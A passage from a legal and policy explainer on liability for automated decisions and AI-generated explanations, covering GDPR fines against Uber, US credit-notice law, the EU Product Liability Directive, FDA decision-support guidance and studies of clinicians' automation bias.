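PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the authority published no breakdown of the fine between the two breaches. Most of it is probably for the automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, presents the fine as one for automated decisions and links the failure to inform drivers to an earlier €10 million fine, from December 2023. In the decision imposing that earlier fine, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected, among other things, that Uber offered drivers its guidance notes only in English.

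Uber has appealed, and no court has ruled on the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and describes its fraud suspensions as usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the GDPR allows up to 4%. It could still be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites an analysis from May that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were under challenge.

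None of this money would go to the drivers. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to get them compensation. Some drivers had earlier gone to court to get an explanation. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain several deactivations, and that October a lower court found that Uber had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalty payments. In the Netherlands such payments go to the claimant, so they can give even someone who cannot prove a loss a financial reason to enforce a right to an explanation.

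### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage, financial or not, because of a breach of the regulation. The claimant must prove the breach, the damage and the causal link between them. The controller can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.

The CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), it accepted that feelings such as anger or worry can count as damage if the claimant proves them. The amounts are often small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people whose only harm was losing control of data that strangers had copied from Facebook.

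Suppose Ines borrowed elsewhere and paid €900 more in interest. If she claims only that the bank failed to explain its refusal, she has to prove that a proper explanation would have got her the cheaper loan. Otherwise she can recover little more than the cost of chasing the bank and perhaps something for distress. She may do better to claim that the refusal was itself an unlawful automated decision under Article 22. She would then have to show that the bank would have approved the loan if it had decided lawfully, with a person reviewing her file, but not what a proper explanation would have changed. The Uber drivers are in a stronger position, because a driver who was already earning can point to the days on which he earned nothing.

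### Misleading reasons in US credit law

An American applicant does not need to show that a machine made the decision. The leading case is *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), in which a finance company turned a man down for a car loan. The company sent him a form letter giving the reason as "credit references are insufficient". It marked the section on information from outside sources as inapplicable, although it had used a credit bureau's report on him.

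A federal appeal court overturned a judgment that had favoured the company on both points. It found the stated reason too vague for the applicant to know what was lacking, and it did not excuse the company for taking the phrase from the official sample form. Congress had wanted notices to help applicants correct refusals based on wrong or incomplete information, but he could not use this notice to do that.

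Courts have since been more lenient with lenders. In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney* (1986), a federal court in Missouri accepted "type of bank references" and "type of credit references" as sufficient reasons, although the applicant could not tell from them which type the store preferred. The *Fischl* claim about the undisclosed credit report would probably fail today. In *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), another appeal court held that a 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets only public authorities enforce that disclosure duty. Most courts agree.

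A claimant in federal court also has to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, then told them in a confusing pair of letters. The Supreme Court let only the named plaintiff claim over the letters, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened them. An appeal court had been more generous about missing information in *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), where an employer withdrew a job offer because of a background check without first showing the applicant the report. The court held that losing the chance to give her side was a sufficient injury. Together, these rulings favour applicants who read the letter and acted on it, or who would have done so if they had received the information.

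An applicant who wins under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her lawyer's fees. However many false letters a creditor sent, punitive damages in a class action cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less, so they are small for a large bank.

### Deceptive and careless statements

Outside credit, an American who receives a false explanation can turn to the law on deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits statements that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choices. It applies even if the company did not intend to mislead, so a bug can be enough. Only the Commission can sue under this statute, but many states have similar laws under which consumers can sue. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also covers misleading statements and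 omissions, and since 2022 member states have had to give individual consumers a remedy. A refused applicant would have to show that the false reason could affect a decision about a transaction, such as whether to apply again.

Someone who relies on a careless statement can also sue for negligent misstatement. The best-known case about software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the journey.

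Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. He received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

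The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning fits a bank whose language model writes refusal letters. The bank could not escape liability by blaming the model, and a correct general policy elsewhere on its website would not necessarily protect it. But Moffatt had two advantages over Ines. He had a screenshot of the answer and could compare it with a published rule, while she has nothing to compare her letter with. He was also a customer buying a ticket, and a court might hesitate to hold that a bank owes the same care to an applicant it rejects.

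English courts have partly addressed that hesitation. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a case about a bank's careless reference on a company's finances, the House of Lords accepted that people can sue over careless statements even without a contract. The bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". In *Spring v. Guardian Assurance* (1994), the Lords let a man sue his former employer over a careless reference sent to somebody else. A credit bureau or scoring company that sends a bank false reasons about Ines is in a position comparable to that employer's. But the Lords relied on the close relationship between employer and employee, and Ines has no such relationship with either company.

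### The new Product Liability Directive

Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December.

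Suppose a hospital's triage software gives a man with chest pain a low priority and shows the nurse the reason "normal heart tracing", although it never received one. He waits three hours and suffers lasting heart damage. Whether the nurse should have noticed the error is a separate question of professional fault. Under Article 13, a mistake by a third party such as the nurse does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.

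#### Is an explanation a product?

The manufacturer would first argue that a false reason is only information. The recitals in the final draft, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exclude information such as the content of an e-book. The CJEU made the same distinction under the old law in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

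The patient has a good reply, because the program generated the words "normal heart tracing" while running rather than displaying text someone had already written. One reason given in recital 13 for covering software is that it can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet decided the point. The argument would be weaker for a general article about how the system works, although courts do consider instructions supplied with a product when judging whether the product itself was defective.

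A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The court considers its instructions, its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe by adding warnings, so an on-screen message that "reasons may be inaccurate" would not be enough. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lapse of concentration. It is easy to foresee that a busy nurse will believe a plausible but wrong reason.

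#### Getting the evidence

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If he makes his claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, and recital 42 mentions documents the manufacturer has to compile specially. A patient with no right to an explanation under data protection law could therefore get one through his lawsuit.

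The directive also lets courts presume facts that the patient cannot prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
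- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that what he cannot fully prove is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Under recital 48, the patient has to argue that the difficulties are excessive, but not prove it or explain how the AI system works. That would have changed a dispute like the one in Houston if the teachers had suffered a kind of harm the directive covers.

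The presumption based on safety rules is less useful for now. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs and come with instructions that help deployers interpret the output, but for triage systems these duties start only in December 2027. Until then, the patient has to find a breach of another safety rule, such as one for medical devices.

#### Harm the directive leaves out

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. According to recital 24, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

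That rules out almost every case about credit, jobs or housing. Ines cannot use the directive to recover the €900 in extra interest, however defective the scoring software was. Even if the refusal made her clinically depressed, she would have to show that the software lacked the safety people may expect, and it is unclear what safety means for a program that only ranks borrowers. The directive leaves other claims untouched, so she must rely on the GDPR, consumer credit law and her country's general negligence law.

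#### Which countries are ready?

The patient also needs a national law, because a directive does not by itself give people claims against private companies. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 member states, found that three (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished putting the directive into national law by late summer 2026. Twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress.

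Some countries were still far behind in December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the directive's deadline. Until parliament passes one, an injured Austrian has to rely mainly on the old law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it.

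National laws may also differ. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for a court to presume a defect. The directive does not expressly allow this, so the CJEU may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill part of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed them. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that the defendant's fault influenced the system's output, if the claimant had proved the fault and the influence was reasonably likely.

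This would have let the court presume that the bank's failure to test its explaining software led to the false reason, but only if Ines proved that the bank had never tested it. She would also have had to prove that the false reason cost her money.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026, in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many companies behind one system. The centre-right's answer does not address this problem, because the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but gives an injured person no right to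 compensation.

### Can an explanation prove fault or causation?

An explanation can be evidence in a legal claim as well as the subject of one. If a bank's notice cites an applicant's neighbourhood, she can use the notice to support a discrimination claim, and the bank would struggle to disown a statement the law required it to make.

Refusing to explain a decision can also count against a company in court. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected an engineer of Russian origin without an interview, and she asked why. The CJEU held that she had no right to the information, but that a court could treat the company's refusal to give any as one sign of discrimination.

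A false explanation can be evidence of discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury which disbelieves an employer's stated reason for a dismissal may conclude that the real reason was discrimination, since people who lie about their reasons usually have something to hide. That inference is weaker with software, because a wrong reason may come from a bug or from a surrogate model that missed the real basis of the decision. A claimant would need to show more, for example that a bank knew its explanations didn't match its decisions and left the problem in place.

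To decide causation, courts often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. A list of principal reasons is poor evidence of this because it can omit a fact that decided the outcome, as Nora's first notice omitted her high utilisation. If a bureau had recorded that figure wrongly, it could cite the notice to argue that its error had played no important part. To find out what the error caused, the court would have to run the model again with the correct figure.

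Each side can challenge the other's explanations as unreliable. If Nora's expert uses a program such as LIME to show that the model relied on a suspicious factor, the lender can answer that the program ranks the factors differently under different settings. But the lender cannot then defend its refusal with a list of innocent reasons from the same kind of program. A court that excludes one explanation as unreliable should exclude the other. In practice this usually favours the lender, which can manage without the explanation because it has the model and can rerun it, unless the court orders it to give Nora's expert access.

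Explanations are better evidence of what an organisation knew. If the bank's screens had shown "length of employment" as a reason for refusing people with twenty years in the same job, and the bank had not acted on staff reports of this, Ines could argue that it was careless. A bank that stopped producing explanations to avoid awkward records would be breaking its duty to explain, and would also lack records with which to defend a sound decision.

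### A wrong reason code, from vendor to applicant

Suppose Nora's lender buys its reason codes from a vendor. The vendor's program assigns each factor a number and turns that number into a phrase for the letter. An update shifts the list of phrases by a few lines, so Nora's letter gives "length of residence" and "unable to verify employment" as the reasons for her refusal, although the lender's model uses neither. She spends five months collecting letters from her landlord and employer and getting the credit bureau to correct an old address. When she reapplies, the lender refuses her again.

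A correct letter would have included her high utilisation. She had enough savings to pay her cards down to the level the model accepts, and could then have moved her remaining debt of $4,800 from a card that charges 29% a year to the new one at 19%. Because of the five-month delay, she paid an extra $200 in interest, on top of her expenses and the time she lost.

#### Nora against the lender

Nora's best claim is against the lender under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The reasons are false under any ranking method, so the parties need not argue about reference profiles. She read the letter and acted on it, which gives her the concrete injury that most class members in *TransUnion* lacked. Her expert can rerun the model with lower utilisation to show that she would have passed, and her bank statements show that she could have afforded to pay down the cards.

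The lender's main defence is in Regulation B. A false notice is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error, including a mechanical or electronic one, and the lender shows that it had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. A lender that installed the vendor's update without testing it would struggle to use this defence. Checking even a few letters against the model would have revealed the fault, because the phrases referred to facts that the model does not use. The lender must also correct the notices as soon as possible after discovering the error.

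#### Nora against the vendor

Nora will probably get nothing from the vendor. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to creditors, including those who regularly take part in credit decisions, and a company that only supplies phrases does not clearly take part in them.

She might bring a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to take care that their reports are accurate, but *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019) would make this harder. Software that the mortgage company Fannie Mae licensed to lenders had wrongly shown that a couple had gone through a foreclosure, and they had trouble refinancing their home. A federal appeals court decided, by two judges to one, that Fannie Mae was not a credit bureau, because it supplied a tool that the lenders used to assemble the information.

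A negligence claim would also be difficult, since American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract. A regulator such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has more options, because it can act against both lenders and the companies that provide services to them if they deceive consumers.

#### The same error in Europe

If the lender and the applicant were in the EU, the lender would owe the explanation under consumer credit law and, if the decision was automated, under the GDPR. The vendor could itself be a controller if it calculated scores on its own servers, as in the SCHUFA ruling. If it only processed data on the lender's behalf, it would be liable for breaching the GDPR's duties for processors or for departing from the lender's instructions. If it delivered the software and never handled the applicant's data, she would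 have no GDPR claim against it. The Product Liability Directive would not help her, because she has lost only money and time.

If both companies are liable under the GDPR for the same damage, the applicant can claim the whole amount from either, so she does not have to work out which of them caused the error. The company that pays can then recover the other's share.

#### The lender against the vendor

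In most other cases, the contract between lender and vendor decides who ultimately pays. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024) note in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* that a manufacturer can shift liability to the developer through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A lender would want the vendor to promise that each code matches the factor the model used, and to pay any claims that arise from a mismatch.

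Vendors usually limit such promises. Suppose the faulty update affected 30,000 letters. The lender settles a class action for $30 a person, or $900,000, and spends another $60,000 sending corrected notices. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $250,000, the lender bears the other $710,000. If the contract also excludes indirect losses, the lender could bear even more, because the vendor may argue that payments to refused applicants are indirect losses.

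The cap does not affect Nora, who never agreed to it. In product liability cases, EU law goes further and bars manufacturers from using any contract to limit what they owe an injured person. It generally lets companies divide the cost among themselves, and even lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied it with defective software.

The vendor may also deny fault. Lenders often edit the standard phrases to suit their letters, and the lender's changes could have misaligned the list. To settle this, the lender needs the version of the program that produced Nora's letter, a record of who changed the list and when, and the right to inspect the vendor's records. If the lender did not ask for these when it signed the contract, it may have to pay Nora and be unable to prove that the vendor caused the error.

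## Does an explanation make the professional user responsible for the decision?

An explanation does not by itself make a professional responsible for a decision. A doctor owes her patient proper care whether or not her software explains its advice. The explanation can only change which errors she ought to have noticed. Medical-device law in the United States and the AI Act in the EU both rely on professionals to catch a program's errors, but in experiments explanations have often done little to help them do so. Blaming a professional for following bad advice is therefore fair only if she had the time, the information and the authority to disagree.

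Suppose a hospital doctor, Helen Marsh, examines an 84-year-old man who is short of breath. A program rates pneumonia as the most likely cause and shades the areas of his chest X-ray that most influenced this rating. Marsh prescribes antibiotics, but the man has heart failure, and he gets worse for two days before a colleague notices the mistake. When he sues, the program's provider argues that Marsh is responsible for following the recommendation because the shaded X-ray showed her its basis, so she could have checked it.

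It is reasonable to hold someone responsible for an error she could have caught. But the provider also assumes that a person who can see the basis of a recommendation can check it. Researchers can test this assumption because it is about how people behave.

### Software that a doctor can check for herself

The US Congress wrote this assumption into the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016. The Act excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA regulates medical devices, so a provider can sell the excluded software without FDA review.

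The software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines. It must support health professionals, not patients. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

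Marsh's program analyses an X-ray, so it does not meet the first condition and remains a device. A program that suggested treatments from her patient's notes and blood results could meet all four conditions.

The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in guidance of 29 January 2026, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Under the guidance, a provider can meet the fourth condition by telling the doctor what the software is for, which data it needs, and how the provider developed and tested it. The doctor should be able to judge whether the test data included patients like hers. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected. The FDA gives the example of a program that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's record matches the criteria in the clinical guidelines.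 The guidance is not binding, and a provider may meet the condition in another way.

The FDA considers no explanation sufficient when a decision is urgent, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. A program that raises an alarm for sepsis or a stroke is therefore always a device. The agency also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor in a hurry is more likely to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the program did not mention it.

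### What the FDA changed in 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options, or a risk score for a particular disease. The agency relaxed this position in January, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Such software may still count as a device, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This covers, for example, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours still needs FDA review.

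The FDA also expects less detail. A provider can summarise its general approach, start with the information that matters most for the decision, and make the rest available to doctors who want it. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger think companies with complex or secret algorithms will welcome this. But they ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients.

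A shorter explanation is not necessarily worse, because a busy doctor may read half a page but ignore ten pages. Showing only one option is more of a concern, because the doctor can simply accept it instead of having to compare several. The FDA has thus made it easier to sell software that encourages doctors to agree with it, and relies on their own review to make this safe.

The guidance determines which software the FDA regulates, not who pays when a patient is harmed. But the two are connected, because if the FDA does not review a program on the grounds that doctors can check its advice, doctors may be the only people outside the company who check it.

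### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be intelligible and overseen by a person, and it also sets rules on accuracy, risk management and record-keeping. A high-risk system must still meet the other requirements even if a professional can understand it.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any capability the system has to produce information that helps explain its output.

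Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. The EU's legislators therefore knew about this tendency, but Article 14 does not require providers to show that users actually catch errors.

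Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

None of these articles puts a duty on an employee who oversees a system. If Marsh's hospital gave her no training, the hospital would be in breach. But a doctor who runs her own practice is a deployer and would have to comply with Article 26 herself.

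The Digital Omnibus on AI has delayed all three articles and the other high-risk rules. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices, which would include Marsh's program, from 2 August 2028. The exemption for older systems applies here too. For now, European courts have to judge a doctor's reliance on software mainly under ordinary medical negligence law.

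### Malpractice and the learned intermediary

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The standard is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation, and expert witnesses usually tell the court what that is.

A doctor cannot hand this duty over to a program. Holland & Knight (2018), a US law firm, commented on a New Jersey lawsuit over a weight-loss program that had apparently recommended a combination of two prescription drugs. The firm expected courts to hold that the prescribing doctor still owed the patient proper medical judgement, whatever the program recommended.

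The learned-intermediary rule may also protect the manufacturer of a medical product. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. For prescription drugs and devices, most American courts require the manufacturer to warn only the doctor, because they expect the doctor to weigh the risks for each patient. The rule protects the manufacturer only if the warning was adequate.

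American courts have seldom had to apply this rule to software, but an explanation could serve much the same purpose as a warning. If the provider had told Marsh that its program often mistakes heart failure for pneumonia in very old patients, it could fairly argue that she should have taken this into account. If the program had shaded the man's lungs although it had relied on his age, the explanation would have been unfaithful, and the provider would have misinformed Marsh, the intermediary on whom its defence depends.

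Software providers also use contracts to leave responsibility with doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a program that screened people for heart abnormalities. The software company was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

According to testimony in the court's opinion (available from FindLaw), the program marked each test result as "normal" or "abnormal", and no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. Both the doctor and the patient then received the report. A patient who reads "normal" may see no reason to ask what his doctor thinks, so it is hard to treat the doctor as an intermediary between the product and the patient.

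Ines's loan officer risks much less than Marsh does. A refused applicant would sue the bank, which is normally liable for its employees' mistakes. The officer might still get a reprimand or lose her job over a flag she had little reason to question.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

The patient's lawyer can ask Marsh why she did not think for herself if she follows a wrong recommendation, or why she ignored the answer on her screen if she rejects a correct one.

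In 2019 the American health-law scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that the law generally protects a doctor who provides standard care, whatever the program recommends. The legally safest way to use a program is therefore to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. That defeats much of its purpose, because a program is most useful when it correctly finds that an unusual treatment would suit a patient better.

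Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested in 2021 whether potential jurors agree. In their study, 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story in which a program recommended standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the program recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently if she accepted it. When it recommended unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient if she rejected it and gave standard care. Jurors may therefore be readier to excuse a doctor who follows unusual advice than the three earlier scholars feared.

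In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care. The table shows the share who decided that the radiologist had failed.

| What the program did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no program | 56.3% | 65.2% |
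| The program missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The program found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged a radiologist who overruled a correct program much more harshly than one who had no program. They were only slightly more lenient towards a radiologist who made the same mistake as the program than towards one who had no program, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Participants tended to be more lenient if they were told how often the program was wrong.

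These participants answered alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. The experiments show that jurors blame a doctor for rejecting good advice. But neither experiment varied whether the program explained its advice, so they don't show whether jurors would blame the doctor more if she had seen the reasons for it.

### A model of the doctor's incentives

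*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) analyses how liability could influence what doctors do. It compares two imaginary systems, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that justifies its diagnosis as precisely as another doctor would.

With the Oracle, suppose that the program is right with probability p and that L is the cost of being fully liable. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis bears the whole cost. If she accepts a wrong one, she bears only a share of it, s, because she can argue that the program misled her. Her expected costs are:

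accepting: (1 − p) × s × L

rejecting: p × L

Accepting the program's advice costs her less whenever p is greater than s ÷ (1 + s). If she would bear half the cost of a shared mistake, this threshold is one-third, so accepting protects her even if the program is wrong almost two-thirds of the time. Even if she would bear the full cost (s = 1), the program only has to be right more than half the time. Wei and colleagues call this strategic agreement a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

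The participants in Bernstein's experiment blamed the radiologist almost as much when the program had made the same mistake, which suggests that s is close to 1. Even then, the doctor would still have an incentive to agree with the program, because nobody would buy a diagnostic program that is wrong half the time. But the model leaves out what the doctor learns from the patient. If Marsh hears fluid in the man's lungs and sees swelling in his ankles, she no longer has to treat p as her best guess about this case.

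With the AI Colleague, Wei and colleagues assume that the doctor alone is liable for accepting a wrong diagnosis or rejecting a correct one, since the explanation should have enabled her to tell them apart. She can either accept every diagnosis or assess each one. Her expected costs are now:

accepting everything: (1 − p) × L

assessing each case: (1 − kpE) × (1 − p) × L + (1 − k) × (1 − pE) × p × L

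Here k is how diligent she is and E is how good the explanation is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Her chance of catching an error is k × p × E. The second half of the formula is the loss from wrongly rejecting correct diagnoses.

Suppose the program is right 70% of the time. Accepting everything then costs a doctor 0.30L on average. With a perfect explanation and a diligence of 0.9, assessing each case costs her 0.13L. With an explanation half as good (E = 0.5) and a diligence of 0.6, assessing costs her 0.42L, more than accepting everything. Assessing costs less than accepting everything for anyone whose diligence is above 0.5 if the explanation is perfect, but only for those above 0.81 if E is 0.5.

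Wei and colleagues conclude that explanations return control to doctors, and that regulators should consider explainability as well as accuracy when they certify a diagnostic system. They make an exception for explanations that do not match what the system did, because even a careful doctor could not have noticed the mismatch. In that case, the provider could be solely responsible.

The payoffs are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the formula for catching errors. That formula includes the disputed assumption that a better explanation makes a doctor better at spotting mistakes. It also implies that errors are easier to catch in a more accurate program, although a doctor who has seen a program succeed 99 times may well pay less attention to the hundredth case. Finally, it leaves out the time and effort that checking takes.

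If explanations do not help doctors catch errors, E is effectively zero, and even a diligent doctor never does better by assessing each case than by accepting every output. But as long as the law treats the program as a colleague, she remains fully liable for its mistakes. A poor explanation could therefore take away the excuse she had with the Oracle without benefiting her.

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, also sees a danger in the Oracle. In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, it warns doctors that their liability will probably increase if they rely on tools whose developers are not transparent. This need not contradict Wei and colleagues, because a court could excuse a doctor for an error she had no way of seeing and still fault her for trusting a tool that nobody could check. That would be harsh on a doctor employed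 by a hospital, since the hospital usually chooses the software.

### Do explanations help professionals catch errors?

The best-known test of this is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Clinicians from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw a program's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations shaded the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the program.

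Some predictions came from an ordinary program and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without any program, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | +2.9 | +4.4 |
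| Biased program | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased program did far more harm than the ordinary one did good, and the explanations did not reliably reduce the harm. The difference of about two points in the second row could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit of several points.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the program was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly did not use this evidence of the error, and about two-thirds had not known that such programs could be systematically biased.

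Marsh was in nearly the same position. If the program had shaded her patient's bones, a lawyer could tell a jury that the error was obvious. But the experiment suggests that many competent clinicians would have missed it, and malpractice law holds her only to the standard of a competent clinician.

A 2024 experiment by Drew Prinster and colleagues suggests that a more specific explanation can strengthen misplaced trust. They gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with advice from a simulated program. Some doctors saw the relevant part of the image marked, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. Marked images helped when the advice was correct. Doctors who saw them were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. They did not help doctors reject wrong advice, and the figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations.

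Training does not seem to solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half received correct recommendations from a language model. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their average diagnostic score was 73.3%, against 84.9% for the first group. Language models write fluently, which may make a wrong recommendation look well reasoned.

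In a 2024 study with more encouraging results, Julian Senoner and colleagues compared plain predictions with predictions that came with a heatmap, an image shaded to show where the program had found a problem. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7.

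The difference may lie in what the explanation lets people verify. A factory worker can check a marked spot for a scratch. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows a clinician which part of the image the program relied on, but the clinician still has to work out whether the shadow there means pneumonia or heart failure.

In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this idea in experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a program's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and they made the program's answer much easier to check. They made little difference when checking took about as much work with the explanation as without it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed the wider research and reached a similar view, that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the advice.

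The assumption behind the law therefore holds only for some explanations. The kidney program in the FDA's example is promising on this view, because a doctor can compare the patient's record with a published guideline line by line. She cannot do the same with a risk score that comes with a paragraph about "statistical modelling".

### The nearest human gets the blame

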